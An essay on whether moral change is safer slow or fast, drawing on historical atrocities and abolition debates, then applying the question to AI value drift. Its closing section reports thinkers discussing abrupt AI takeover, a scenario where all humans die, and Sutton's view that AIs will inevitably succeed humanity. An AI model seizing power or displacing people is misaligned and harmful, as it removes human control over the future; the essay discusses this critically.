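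Baker also thinks that a revolution needs dissidents who are trying to change morality, whereas Cecilie Eriksen thinks a revolution can be unintended. Pleasants connects the idea of a moral revolution with progress, but Baker and Eriksen do not. Definitions like these can settle a question before anyone looks at the evidence. If a revolution must be fast, as Appiah's definition suggests, we learn nothing by finding that past revolutions were fast. If it must be an improvement, we can't use a list of revolutions to judge whether radical change usually turns out well.

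### Rapid changes for the worse

In 1931, the German government issued guidelines that required doctors to obtain consent before experimenting on people. Hitler came to power in January 1933, and by July his government had passed a law under which doctors forcibly sterilised about 400,000 people. From 1939, doctors selected disabled patients to be killed. Klenk and colleagues report that Baker regards Nazi medical ethics as a moral revolution for the worse.

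Germany's treatment of Jews changed just as fast. In 1932 German Jews were citizens with equal rights. The government removed them from the civil service in 1933 and took away their citizenship in 1935, and by 1941 Germans were murdering Jews in large numbers.

The ideas behind this change had also circulated for a long time. Antisemitism was centuries old, and in 1920 a German lawyer and a psychiatrist had published a book in favour of killing people whose lives they considered worthless. So long discussion before a sudden change is not evidence that the change will be good.

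China's Cultural Revolution was even faster. Mao Zedong launched it in May 1966 and encouraged young people to attack old customs and anyone in authority who seemed insufficiently revolutionary. That August, students at a girls' school in Beijing beat their deputy headteacher to death, in a country where people had respected teachers for more than two thousand years. Estimates of the total number killed in the Cultural Revolution range from several hundred thousand to two million. The Communist Party itself condemned it in 1981.

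It is hard to know how many people's values really changed in either country. Some participants were sincere, while others joined in out of fear, as Kuran's theory predicts. But the victims suffered either way, and gradualists can reasonably point out that a slower process would have given opponents more time to organise or escape.

### Slow changes for the worse

Atlantic slavery grew over more than three centuries, during which Europeans had plenty of time to reconsider. Virginia, for example, wrote slavery into law in small steps. The first recorded Africans arrived in 1619, and some who came in the early decades gained their freedom and owned land. In 1662, the colony's assembly decided that a child would be enslaved or free depending on the mother's status. In 1667, it decided that baptism would not free a slave, and in 1705 it collected such rules into a full slave code. Black people,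 most of them enslaved, made up about 7% of the colony's population in 1680 and more than 40% in 1750.

The justifications for slavery changed slowly too. In 1452, the pope authorised the king of Portugal to enslave Muslims and pagans, which made religion the main excuse. As more slaves became Christians, slaveholders relied increasingly on race. Edward Long, a Jamaican planter, claimed in 1774 that Africans were a separate species. In 1837, Senator John C. Calhoun of South Carolina called slavery "a positive good". In 1861, the vice-president of the Confederacy said his new government rested on the inequality of the races.

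The history of slavery counts strongly against the claim that slow change lets people notice their mistakes. Many people noticed, including the slaves, but those who profited used the time to write better defences of slavery. Its slow growth also let it become part of the law, the economy and family inheritance, which made it harder to remove.

Foot-binding probably spread even more slowly. Each generation of Chinese parents needed only to copy the families just above them in rank, so no generation chose to move from a society without bound feet to one in which most women had them.

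### Fast and slow, better and worse

If "fast" means that most of the change took place within about thirty years, there are clear examples of all four combinations.

| | For the better | For the worse |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast** | End of slavery in Saint-Domingue; end of duelling in England; end of foot-binding in Dingxian; American support for same-sex marriage | Nazi persecution and medicine; the Cultural Revolution; Napoleon's return of slavery to Guadeloupe |
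| **Slow** | Fall in European homicide; religious toleration in England, from Protestant dissenters in 1689 to atheists in Parliament in 1888; decline of arranged marriage in China | Growth of Atlantic slavery and its racial doctrines; spread of foot-binding |

The British campaign against slavery could go in either row. It was slow if we count all 51 years, but fast if we treat ending the slave trade and ending colonial slavery as separate reforms and count only their turning points.

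The table refutes the claims that the great moral improvements were always slow and that slow change is always safe. But it can't show whether fast or slow change succeeds more often, because it lists four fast changes for the better and three for the worse, and adding two more atrocities would reverse that result.

Choosing well-known cases also distorts the proportions of good and bad changes. Suppose history contained 1,000 rapid moral changes, of which 300 were good and 700 bad. If writers on moral change discuss one in ten of the good ones and one in a hundred of the bad ones, readers will see 30 good cases and 7 bad ones. They will conclude that 81% of rapid changes turn out well, when the true figure is 30%. Klenk and colleagues suspect a bias of this kind in the philosophical literature, where authors approve of almost every moral revolution they use as an example.

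The opposite bias is possible too. People readily recognize a massacre as a disaster, but they may not notice a custom getting slightly crueller in each generation. If they don't, lists of historical disasters will contain too few slow ones, and rapid change will look more dangerous than it is.

It is also unclear what counts as one case. Abolition in the Americas could count as one slow change, from the 1770s to 1888, when Brazil became the last country there to end slavery. It could also count as about twenty national changes, many of them fast, but these would not be independent evidence because the countries influenced one another.

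The two rapid disasters in Germany and China ended within about twelve years, while Atlantic slavery lasted for centuries. But Nazi rule ended because other countries won a war, and it might have lasted much longer if they had lost, so this comparison is weak evidence that societies correct sudden mistakes sooner.

A fairer comparison would start with a list of changes chosen without regard to their results, such as every change in the law on marriage, punishment and forced labour in fifty countries since 1800. One group of researchers could record how fast each change happened, and another could judge the results without knowing the speed. They would still have to allow for the circumstances, because governments often act quickly in response to a war or an economic collapse, and the crisis itself could cause harm that seems to come from the speed.

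## Does slow change prevent more harm than it prolongs?

Nobody has counted how often fast and slow changes turn out well, so gradualists have to argue from the risk of mistakes. If reformers usually know too little to foresee what a reform will do, a society that changes slowly may avoid some disasters. It will also leave existing wrongs in place for longer, and the people who suffer those wrongs rarely recommend waiting.

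### Burke on inherited institutions

The Irish-born politician Edmund Burke published *Reflections on the Revolution in France* in November 1790, sixteen months after the fall of the Bastille. By then the National Assembly had abolished noble titles, taken over the Church's property and redrawn France's internal boundaries. Burke disliked several of these measures in themselves, but he also attacked the attempt to rebuild a whole society at once on untried principles.

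Burke's main argument is about the limits of what one person can know. In passages that Libertarianism.org reprints as *Prudential Statecraft and the True Social Contract*, he compares government to an experimental science that takes more experience than anyone can gain in a lifetime. He warns that a plan that starts well may end badly, and that a country's prosperity may depend on something that looks trivial. He suspects that each person's stock of reason is small, and that people do better to draw on "the general bank and capital of nations and of ages". He therefore urges "infinite caution" in pulling down an institution that has worked tolerably well for centuries.

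Burke also thought that slow reformers learn more. In *Select Works of Edmund Burke, vol. 2*, he writes that they can watch the effect of each step and let its success or failure guide the next. They also have time to hear from other people. He says that every plan he had seen improved after comments from people much less able than its author. He accepted the objection that such reform might take many years, but thought it should. He argued that if caution is wise when we build with brick and timber, it becomes a duty when we are dealing with "sentient beings", whom a sudden change can make miserable.

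Burke thought that a state without any means of change could not preserve itself, but that reformers should alter only the part at fault. He accepted revolution only when people had no other choice.

Burke warned that if a monarch ever regained full control of France, nothing would restrain him, because the Assembly had abolished the orders of society that once limited royal power. Events bore out this fear when Napoleon seized power nine years later. But some rapid reforms of the same period lasted. The Assembly granted French Jews equal citizenship in 1791, and they have kept it, apart from some restrictions under Napoleon and the persecution of the Second World War.

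Burke's views are hard to use in an argument from moral progress. He thought that "no discoveries are to be made, in morality", and that people had understood liberty long before his time as well as they ever would. He recommended caution to protect what people had inherited, not because he expected slow change to make people better.

### Hayek and Popper on what reformers can know

The economist Friedrich Hayek made the argument about knowledge more exact. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he explains that when a source of tin fails, the price rises and thousands of people use less tin without knowing why. No planner could have given them the right instructions, because the relevant facts, such as which workshop can manage with another metal, are scattered among people who may never have put them into words. Hayek later argued that customs and moral rules also carry the experience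 of many people, an idea close to the one behind Hanson's theory of cultural drift. He thought nobody could safely redesign a society's whole morality, because we often don't know what depends on a rule.

Hayek still left room for a good deal of change. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), he preferred moral rules that people keep voluntarily, because someone willing to face disapproval can break one, and others can see whether the new way works better. In the book's closing essay, on why he was not a conservative, he criticised conservatives for distrusting new things simply because they are new. He later accepted, in *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, that legislatures must sometimes radically correct inherited law, especially where one side had shaped it in its own interest. One of his examples was the law on masters and servants.

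This exception is broad, because the comparison with prices works only if the people affected can respond. Someone who finds tin too expensive can buy less of it. An enslaved person on a Jamaican plantation could not refuse the terms, so their knowledge of slavery had hardly any effect on the island's laws. A custom like this reflects the experience of those who had a say in it, but little of what its victims knew.

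The philosopher Karl Popper wanted reformers to experiment. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, the rise of fascism and the Second World War prompted him to write *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), which contrasts two methods of reform. "Utopian" reformers design an ideal society and try to rebuild everything to match it. When something goes wrong, they have changed so much that nobody can tell which change did the harm, and they have a motive to silence those who complain. "Piecemeal" reformers look for the worst existing evils and alter one institution at a time, such as unemployment insurance or the courts, so their mistakes are smaller and easier to trace. Popper thought a free society resembles science because both depend on criticism and a willingness to admit mistakes (Gedutis, 2003, *Science and the Idea of Social Engineering (I)*).

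Piecemeal reform can be quick and far-reaching. Popper counted some constitutional reforms as piecemeal, and he accepted even violent revolution against a tyranny that allows no peaceful reform, as long as its only aim is to establish a democracy. He mainly wanted people to be free to criticise a reform and able to undo it. He also objected to making one generation suffer for the happiness of later ones. He had revolutionaries in mind, but the same objection applies to a cautious reformer who keeps people enslaved so that their grandchildren can be freed in an orderly way.

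### Is a norm's age evidence that it does good?

Buchanan and Powell argue that harmful norms can survive for many reasons. They are responding to a version of the argument, common among defenders of old customs, that a rule must be useful if it has lasted for centuries. This version appeals to cultural evolution.

Some harmful norms were once useful. Herders in lawless regions could lose everything to thieves, so a reputation for violent revenge protected them. Their descendants may still answer insults with violence long after their regions gained police. Other norms serve a powerful minority. Many former colonies kept criminal justice systems that their colonial rulers had built to suppress the population, because the new elites also benefited from them. Duelling and female genital cutting lasted partly because nobody could safely be the first to stop. People also copy celebrities, including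 those who oppose vaccination.

A norm that looks pointless may once have had a use, but that does not make it worth keeping. Buchanan and Powell suggest that some taboos work like parade-ground drill, which is useless in battle but trains soldiers to obey. The biblical ban on cooking a young goat in its mother's milk may have kept Israelites away from a rival Canaanite ritual. Explaining how such a rule spread means describing its past effects, which may differ from its present ones.

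They conclude that a norm's survival isn't even weak evidence that it does good. This goes slightly too far, since a custom that has lasted a thousand years has at least not destroyed the society that practises it, while we can't yet tell whether a custom invented last year will. But avoiding destruction is a very low standard, which slavery also met.

Conservatives also compare society to a seamless web, in which cutting one thread may unravel the whole. Buchanan and Powell think this picture is incompatible with trust in cultural evolution. They draw on the biologist Richard Lewontin's argument that natural selection can improve one feature of an animal only if that feature can vary without upsetting most of the others. Similarly, if every custom depended on every other, each small change would have done too much damage for any society to adapt. Either societies can survive changes to their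 norms, or we have no reason to think that evolution arranged those norms well. Buchanan and Powell think societies are more like webs with seams, with denser connections within parts than between them, and that one part can sometimes take over the work of another.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that all change is dangerous, but Lewontin's condition is about small changes, so it doesn't show that large ones are safe. A house that can stand while builders replace any single beam may still collapse if they remove ten at once. So far, the argument fits Burke's advice to change only the part at fault.

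### Contained trials

Buchanan and Powell accept that abandoning a norm can do unforeseen harm. They give the example of a rule that stigmatises unmarried mothers, which obviously makes these women suffer. But in a society that gives unmarried mothers no support, the rule might also keep other women from falling into poverty, and whether it does more good than harm depends on disputed predictions. They add that giving up one norm may be safe only if people enforce another. For example, if a country stops imprisoning debtors, lenders may disappear unless its courts can make borrowers pay in some other way.

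Buchanan and Powell therefore recommend trying a change in a limited form first. For example, some places legalise same-sex marriage before others, a government permits marijuana only for medical use, or doctors may help patients to die only under strict conditions. People can then see the results and reverse the change if they are bad. Buchanan and Powell also list predictions of disaster that did not come true, including claims that marriages between races would bring social chaos and that in vitro fertilisation would do terrible psychological damage. Such lists are less informative than they look, because people who favour reform have little reason to collect warnings that proved correct.

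A trial can also mislead. Maine banned the sale of alcohol in 1851, and most American states had a similar ban before national Prohibition began in 1920. But for most of that time drinkers in a dry state could order alcohol from a wet one, so people could learn little from the state bans about how large the illegal trade would become once every state was dry. Congress and the states corrected the failure in less than fourteen years by repealing Prohibition in 1933, partly because voters who disliked the result could say so and elect other people.

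Buchanan and Powell allow an exception for the worst norms. If a norm does people horrific harm, arbitrarily benefits one group and plainly lacks any justification, people may be right to abandon it without waiting for a trial. Slavery fits this description better than almost any other institution. Yet most politicians who wanted to end it, including Burke, wanted to do so gradually.

### Burke's plan for ending slavery

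Burke drafted his *Sketch of the Negro Code* around 1780, several years before Britain had a national campaign against the slave trade. He proposed to regulate the trade and slavery until both could end without "great inconveniences". Under his plan, slave ships could carry at most one adult per ton and a half of capacity. Inspectors on the African coast would stop traders from selling anyone who had been kidnapped or could read. In the West Indies, a slave over thirty who had three children born in marriage and a minister's certificate of good conduct could buy freedom at a price set by magistrates. The plan set no date by which everyone would be free.

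In April 1792 Burke sent the draft to Henry Dundas, the home secretary. Burke had supported complete abolition of the slave trade in Parliament in 1789, and his covering letter said that, considering the trade alone, he would rather abolish it outright than let it continue as it was. But he feared that while slavery lasted, an illegal trade would replace the legal one and be impossible to regulate. He also believed that slavery had left enslaved people unable to do anything for themselves, and that others had to prepare them for freedom, partly by compulsion.

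A week before Burke wrote, Dundas had persuaded the House of Commons to add the word "gradually" to a motion against the slave trade. Mullen (2021), in *Henry Dundas*, calls him a "great delayer" of abolition. The Henry Dundas Committee for Public Education on Historic Scotland, which defends his reputation, answers that the motion was certain to fail until he amended it. They could both be right, since the amendment may have won a majority for the principle of abolition while making it easier for opponents to delay carrying it out. British ships carried away roughly half a million more Africans before the trade became illegal in 1807.

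### Elizabeth Heyrick's case for immediate abolition

When abolitionists turned to slavery itself in 1823, they again asked for gradual change. Elizabeth Heyrick, a Quaker from Leicester, attacked this policy a year later in *Immediate, Not Gradual Abolition*. She thought gradual emancipation was so useful to slaveholders that they must have invented it. In her view, people feel most strongly about an injustice when they first learn of it. If campaigners ask them to tolerate it for a few more years, they get used to it, and this "gradual indifference" protects slavery better than any argument could.

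Heyrick was also angry that the proposals before Parliament would free only the children of slaves and leave about 800,000 people in slavery until they died. She argued that relief should go first to those who had suffered most.

Gradualists argued that sudden freedom would harm people who were not ready for it. Heyrick answered that nobody would suggest rescuing a man gradually from the jaws of a shark. She also argued that slaves could not learn to use freedom while they lacked it, so it made no sense to keep them in bondage until they were ready. In response to fears of disorder, she said that freed people would still have to obey the law and would have less reason for revenge once their masters could no longer whip them.

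Heyrick thought that compromise had gained nothing, since the planters were as furious about gradual emancipation as about immediate emancipation. They wanted £64 million in compensation if they lost their slaves. She replied that the slaves had a prior claim to compensation, for their years of unpaid work.

She relied on Thomas Clarkson, a leading abolitionist, for evidence that immediate freedom was safe. He had studied more than 500,000 freed people, most of them in Saint-Domingue, and reported no case of bad behaviour. That report is not believable. Toussaint Louverture's government used soldiers to keep freed people working on the plantations, so their staying is not good evidence that they chose to. In 1804 Haiti's first ruler had several thousand of the remaining French inhabitants killed, but this was a decade after emancipation and shortly after Napoleon's army had tried to restore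 slavery. The massacre is therefore better evidence that restoring slavery was dangerous than that ending it was.

Heyrick was wrong about how slavery would end. She expected a boycott of slave-grown sugar to end it within months, without Parliament, and claimed that one person in ten taking part would be enough. She may have been right about enthusiasm, since the national anti-slavery society dropped the word "gradual" in 1830 and petitioning peaked three years later. But a large slave revolt in Jamaica and the 1832 reform of Parliament also helped bring about the change.

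### Who stayed unfree, and for how long?

Pennsylvania's legislature passed the first American gradual emancipation law on 1 March 1780. *An Act for the Gradual Abolition of Slavery*, reproduced by the Pennsylvania Historical and Museum Commission, begins by thanking God for America's deliverance from British tyranny and promising to extend "a Portion of that freedom to others". Anyone already enslaved, even a child born the day before, stayed enslaved for life unless the owner failed to register them by November. Children born to enslaved mothers after the law passed had to work for the mother's owner until they were 28, so nobody became free under this rule until 1808.

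Some people waited even longer for freedom than the law suggests. Afrolumens, a website on African American history in Pennsylvania, describes owners who also registered the children of these 28-year servants for service. A man in Lancaster registered Hannah Boyle as the child of a slave in 1805, and her daughter, Chloe Ann, in 1827. A full term would have kept Chloe Ann in service until about 1855.

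Yet slavery in the state shrank much faster than the law required. The Pennsylvania Historical and Museum Commission gives the number of slaves as 3,737 in 1790, 1,706 in 1800, 795 in 1810 and 64 in 1840. Some owners freed people voluntarily, abolitionists bought others in order to free them, and many escaped. These numbers overstate the progress because they largely leave out the children who were legally servants. Owners could also avoid the law by moving people to other states. While George Washington lived in Philadelphia as president, he periodically sent his slaves out of Pennsylvania so that they could not claim freedom as residents.

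Other northern states copied the method. Mount Vernon's *Gradual Abolition Act of 1780* describes several of their laws, which set different ages of freedom.

| Law | Age at which children born later became free | End of legal slavery |
|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania, 1780 | 28 | 1847 |
| Connecticut, 1784 | 25 | 1848 |
| New York, 1799 | 28 for men, 25 for women | 1827 |
| New Jersey, 1804 | 25 for men, 21 for women | 1865 |

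An 1846 New Jersey law renamed the state's remaining slaves "apprentices for life", and a few were still in bondage when the Thirteenth Amendment freed them.

The best defence of Pennsylvania's law is that a stronger one might have failed. It passed by 34 votes to 21, so seven members changing sides would have defeated it, and opponents tried to repeal it the next year. In Milestone Documents' *Pennsylvania*, the historian Paul Finkelman calls the 28-year term "far too long" but considers the law mostly successful. This defence treats gradual emancipation as the most its supporters could get, not as a delay that slaves or anyone else needed. Massachusetts courts ruled in the early 1780s that slavery was incompatible with the new state constitution, and the 1790 census recorded no slaves there. Some owners may still have kept people in bondage, but the state did not suffer the disorder that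 gradualists feared.

Britain's colonies provide a closer comparison. When Parliament's abolition act took effect in August 1834, it freed children under six at once. Most of the others became "apprentices", who had to work up to 45 hours a week without pay. The act was due to free household servants and craftsmen in 1838 and field workers in 1840. Until then, magistrates could order floggings, and some Jamaican workhouses punished apprentices on treadmills. After campaigners in Britain publicised this treatment, the colonies released everyone in 1838. Britain paid the owners £20 million in compensation and paid the former slaves nothing.

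At least 600,000 people served as apprentices for four years each, which comes to about 2.4 million years of compulsory work that the government justified as training for freedom. But Antigua and Bermuda skipped apprenticeship and freed everyone in 1834. Antigua, a sugar island with about 29,000 slaves, had neither a massacre nor a collapse in sugar production. Planters owned nearly all the land on the small island, so freed people had little choice but to keep working for them. Planters in Jamaica could reasonably have expected more of their workers to leave. That would have cost the planters money, but it was no reason to think that the workers were unready to be free.

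### Martin Luther King on waiting

Almost 130 years later, American civil rights campaigners heard much the same advice. In April 1963, eight white clergymen in Alabama urged Black residents of Birmingham to stop demonstrating and pursue their case through negotiation and the courts. Martin Luther King replied in *Letter from Birmingham Jail* that Black Americans had waited more than 340 years for their rights, and that "Wait" had "almost always meant 'Never'". That August, at the March on Washington, he warned against "the tranquilizing drug of gradualism".

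King objected mainly to the belief that time itself cures injustice. He thought time was neutral, and that opponents of reform had often used it better than supporters had. The history of school desegregation supports his view. The Supreme Court ruled school segregation unconstitutional in 1954, and a year later told school authorities to end it "with all deliberate speed". Officials used the time to resist, and in the 1963–64 school year only about 1% of Black pupils in the former Confederate states attended school with any white pupils. Prince Edward County, Virginia, closed all its public schools from 1959 to 1964, and many Black children there went without formal schooling for years while white children attended a private academy.

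Change came quickly once the federal government forced it. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 allowed the government to withhold money from segregated schools, and courts later ordered immediate integration. By 1972–73, about 90% of Black pupils in the South attended school with at least some white pupils. The faster policy also caused harm. Many white families moved away or chose private schools, and in Boston, crowds threw stones at buses carrying Black children in 1974. But the slower change of the decade before the Act had not persuaded these opponents either.

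King was willing to delay action for a good reason. He wrote that campaigners should establish the facts and try to negotiate before turning to direct action, and the organisers in Birmingham had put off their demonstrations until after a local election. This delay was short, had a purpose and an end date, and was chosen by people who were themselves suffering from segregation.

### When is a trial worth the wait?

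A simple model with invented numbers can show which factors determine whether to try a reform first or adopt it immediately.

Suppose a reform has a probability *p* of being harmful. If it is harmful and a society adopts it everywhere, it does *k* of harm a year for the *d* years it takes people to find out and reverse it, plus *L* in damage they can't undo. If the reform is good, it removes an existing harm of *h* a year. The society could instead spend *d* years on a trial too small to do much damage, and adopt the reform only if it works.

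Adopting the reform immediately has an expected loss of *p*(*kd* + *L*), because the reform may be a mistake. Running the trial first has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*hd*, because if the reform is good, the trial prolongs the existing harm. The trial is therefore better when the first loss is greater than the second.

Let *p* be 0.2, *k* and *h* both 5, and *d* 10 years.

| Lasting damage if the reform is bad (*L*) | Expected loss from immediate adoption | Expected loss from a trial first | Better choice |
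|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 40 | Immediate adoption |
| 150 | 40 | 40 | Equal |
| 200 | 50 | 40 | Trial |

If people can fully reverse a bad reform, they should adopt this one at once, despite its one in five chance of being harmful. The trial is better only if a mistake would cause more than 150 in permanent damage, equal to thirty years of the harm the reform is meant to remove. Value lock-in would be an extreme case of such damage. When a mistake would do no lasting damage and *k* equals *h*, the trial is better only if the reform is more likely to be bad than good.

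The model overstates the value of trials because it assumes they always give the right answer. Suppose a trial detects only half of bad reforms, and the society then adopts the rest. In the last row, the trial's expected loss rises from 40 to 65, because the society waits ten years and still runs half the risk. Immediate adoption is then better, with an expected loss of 50.

Waiting can also do permanent damage. The children of Prince Edward County never got their lost years of school back. If the ten-year wait adds just 15 in lasting damage whenever the reform is good, the trial's expected loss in the last row rises to 52, and immediate adoption is again the better choice. Burke was right that sudden change can ruin lives, but he was comparing it with an existing order he considered tolerable. For enslaved people, *h* is enormous. If it is 50 a year instead of 5, with everything else the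 same, the trial is better only when a mistake would do more than 1,950 in lasting damage.

Heyrick would have rejected the calculation, at least where it measures a planter's lost income and a slave's lost liberty on the same scale. She thought the planters' interests should not weigh "a feather" against emancipation. Even if their interests count for something, the total depends on how much weight each group's losses get, and the slaves who had to wait for emancipation did not decide how long it should take.

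A government can sometimes avoid the choice by adopting a reform everywhere but only for a limited time. In 1965, Parliament suspended the death penalty for murder in Britain for five years. Hanging would have returned automatically in 1970 if both Houses had not voted in December 1969 to make the change permanent. If the reform had led to more murders, Parliament could have let it lapse, but it could not have reversed those deaths. The old law had also done irreversible harm. The state hanged Timothy Evans in 1950 for killing his baby daughter. Another man living in the same house later confessed to killing Evans's wife, and an inquiry concluded that Evans probably did not kill the child. Evans received a royal pardon in 1966.

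## Does the record apply to changes faster than any before?

Even the fastest moral changes in history took years, and humans argued for them, opposed them and lived with the results. Some researchers expect artificial intelligence (AI) to transform society much faster, and AI systems may come to act on values unlike ours. Debates about AI have therefore returned to the question of whether large changes in values are acceptable if they are slow.

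In 2023, Robin Hanson recorded conversations about this with the AI researcher Katja Grace, Zvi Mowshowitz and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. In Lantz's paraphrase, Hanson mainly argued that human values have always changed greatly, on matters such as gender, family, work and religion, and would keep changing even without AI. He suspected that most fear of AI was fear of the future in general.

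In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, Hanson argues that humans can live by very different values, and that over the last 100,000 years cultures have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy. He expects that pace to increase more than fiftyfold within about a century. If it does, our descendants will soon have values very unlike ours, with or without AI. But the link between values and the economy is looser than this suggests. Average support for emancipative values hardly changed in Asia between 1981 and 2022, while many Asian economies grew extremely fast.

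The three guests resisted in different ways. Grace suggested that people's deepest values, such as enjoying their experiences, had changed much less than their ways of pursuing them. She saw no value in a future where a number in a ledger keeps growing and nobody experiences anything. Mowshowitz expects that most people of the past would endorse most of our values on reflection. He said he would be mostly content even with a galaxy run on the values of China in 2000 BCE, but he attributed this to features of human beings that an AI might lack. Aaronson thought the rate of change mattered most. He said people can accept a change of 1% in each generation, even if it eventually leads somewhere very different, but an abrupt takeover is much more worrying.

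Of the three, only Aaronson gave a gradualist answer. If Grace is right, a future without experience would be just as bad after ten thousand years of gradual change.

### One per cent per generation

Suppose each generation lasts 25 years and replaces 1% of what remains of the original values. After 500 years, or 20 generations, 82% of the original values are left (0.99^20). After 5,000 years, or 200 generations, 13% are left.

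| Replaced in each generation | Left after 500 years | Left after 5,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 13% |
| 2% | 67% | 2% |
| 5% | 36% | Less than 0.01% |

Aaronson probably meant the 1% as an illustration, and some values have changed much faster. American support for same-sex marriage rose by 44 percentage points in 26 years, about one generation. But Grace may be right that some values hardly change. If a tenth of the original values are permanent and the rest erode at 1% per generation, 22% are left after 5,000 years. The finding that people everywhere approve of helping kin and returning favours supports Grace's view somewhat, but we can't tell from it how large the permanent share is.

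The calculation depends on the number of steps, not on how long they take. If a company released a new AI system every six months, and each release replaced 1% of the values of the one before, 200 steps would take a century instead of 5,000 years. Hanson told Aaronson that AI would change in this way, with each version differing little from the last. Someone who thinks small steps are enough has no reason to object to this, so anyone who does object must think that the time between steps, or what people do during it, matters too.

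### What does continuity preserve?

If values change by 1% per generation, grandparents share about 98% of their values with their grandchildren, so people at any point in the 5,000 years would mostly recognise their relatives' outlook. That familiarity would make life more comfortable, but it would also do so in a society that was slowly becoming crueller.

Aaronson compared this with his own life. He has little in common with himself at age two, but he can identify with himself at 30, who could identify with himself at 20, and so on back. An adult looking back at his childhood is like us looking back at our ancestors, but a gradualist wants to know whether our ancestors had reason to accept us. A child also grows up to live the adult's life, while people who died in 1500 got nothing from the society that replaced theirs.

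Consent is harder to preserve, because children absorb many of their values before they are old enough to judge them. Even if 200 generations each accept a change of 1%, nobody has accepted the total loss of 87%. Hanson thinks most people would have voted against the changes of the past if they had understood what was coming, and he credits any long-term progress partly to "widespread ignorance of future change". If he is right, a gradualist who cares about consent can't use history as a model. But the result would depend on who could vote, since the enslaved people of Saint-Domingue would almost certainly have voted against slavery.

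The best reason to want continuity seems to be that it lets people influence what comes next. Aaronson worried partly that an abrupt takeover would give people much less opportunity to shape whatever replaced them. Parents who see their children's values changing can argue, teach by example and sometimes learn something themselves. But whether this influence does good depends on who has it. Virginia's slaveholders had a great deal of influence over the next generation and used it to pass on slavery.

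Time also lets people get used to things. Aaronson imagined Plato arriving in the present, completely disoriented at first, and thought our world might seem ordinary to him after a decade. Hanson answered that many people would expect a human mind to come to accept our values this way, but not an AI. A reader of Aaronson's blog post *Robin Hanson and I discuss the AI future* found a decade plausible, since it takes about twenty years to raise a human, but added that about four years of re-education can radicalise a young person, as in the Cultural Revolution. If people can adapt that quickly to a movement whose members beat teachers to death, Plato's eventual comfort with our values would be little evidence that they are good.

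### Successors and the kind of change

In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), Hanson argues that we instinctively treat future AIs as invading aliens, when they are "literally our descendants". We let our grandchildren develop strange values, so he sees no good reason to demand that AIs agree with us much more closely. He told Grace that AIs would inherit and care about human disputes, because we are making them in our image.

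Mowshowitz accepted that he applied a stricter standard to AI and thought he was right to do so. He said he would be confused and upset if his own grandchildren differed from him as much as he expects future AIs to. A reader of *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* complained that Hanson had made too little of the fact that all humans die in the AI scenario people fear most. Grandchildren with strange values, by contrast, normally let their grandparents live out their lives. A person can therefore welcome a wide range of future values and still object to a change that kills everyone now alive, whether it comes quickly or slowly.

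The computer scientist Richard Sutton, a founder of the branch of AI in which machines learn by trial and error, is more open to humanity being replaced. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, he argues that AIs or AI-enhanced humans will inevitably succeed us, because nobody governs the whole world, researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain power over time. He says people's feelings about this depend a lot on how they see the present. Those who think things are going well will distrust change, but Sutton thinks the current situation is "pretty bad" and humanity's track record is far from perfect.

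Sutton's reasoning is almost the reverse of the argument from moral progress, in which a good record is a reason to keep to the old pace. But dissatisfaction with the present is not enough to justify rapid change. Patel replied that the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both changes, and that a Russian in the 1900s who was unhappy with the tsar should still have asked what kind of change was on offer. This seems right, and it applies equally to slow change, because knowing that a transition will take 200 years doesn't help us predict where it will end.

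Patel suggested treating AIs as sensible parents treat children. Parents shouldn't plan for a son to become president, but they can teach him to be honest and to refuse to do harm, even if people disagree about the foundations of morality. Sutton was sympathetic, and added that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". This condition is attractive but hard to reconcile with his belief that succession is inevitable, because people can't volunteer for something they can't refuse.

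### A century of change in a decade

A commenter on Grace's post *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* accepted that values could drift without AI, but thought AI made the problem urgent by making all change much faster. In the interview *Will MacAskill on AI causing a "century in a decade"* (2025), the philosopher Will MacAskill says that once AI systems can do scientific research as well as people can, companies could run enormous numbers of them, and a hundred years of technological progress might take less than ten. He asks us to imagine the century after 1925 compressed into a decade. The bombing of Hiroshima would have come about three months after the start of the Manhattan Project, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted a little over a day instead of thirteen. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the crisis, thought the American government would probably have acted much more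 aggressively if it had had only 24 hours.

If a century of change were compressed into a decade, human reasoning and institutions would not speed up to match. British voters, for example, elected a new House of Commons 25 times between 1925 and 2025. In such a decade they would do so only two or three times, and each election would have to settle about ten times as much.

MacAskill's compressed century is mainly about technology, and values might not keep up. People could then have to rely on moral ideas formed for an older world when dealing with new powers and new kinds of beings. He points out that AI companies have no clear picture of how humans could live ethically alongside trillions of highly capable AIs, and admits, "I have no clue what that good society looks like." Slow change in values could itself be dangerous here, much as a fixed norm becomes less suited to a changing environment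 in Hanson's theory of cultural drift.

### What should "slow" be measured against?

Values and economies already change much faster than they once did. Hanson told Mowshowitz that the world economy was doubling every quarter of a million years about 20,000 years ago and every thousand years a few centuries ago, and that it now doubles roughly every 15 years. If values change by a similar amount with each doubling, they now change more than sixty times as fast as they did a few centuries ago. A gradualist who thinks the last 500 years went well therefore can't cite them as an example of slow, steady change, because the pace rose steeply during that period.

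In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson asks why anyone should care about clock time instead of the rate at which the most important creatures experience events. AIs that could argue a thousand times as fast as people could get through a year's worth of debate in less than nine hours. If only the AIs' experience counted, a change in values they reached this way would be slow and well considered, even though the humans who had to live with it might have been asleep for most of the debate.

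Counting generations relates the pace of change to human lives, and it fits Inglehart's theory of value change. But replacing old people with young ones could change a society's values very little in a compressed century. If adults live for sixty years after coming of age, only about a sixth of the adult population is replaced in a decade. Either most adults would have to change their minds, as many Americans did about same-sex marriage, or the technology would arrive before a generation had grown up with it.

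The amount of deliberation behind each change seems a better measure, because it comes closest to what slowness is supposed to provide. A society could spend thirty years on a reform and think hard about it for only a few weeks, or settle it in two years of constant public argument. But deliberation often requires trying something and seeing what happens. Hanson said that if people in 1960 had spent twenty years thinking about computers before building any, they probably wouldn't have learned much. Some results also take years to appear, however fast anyone thinks. A ten-year trial of a new rule would be little use if a century's worth of technological change made the rule obsolete during the trial.

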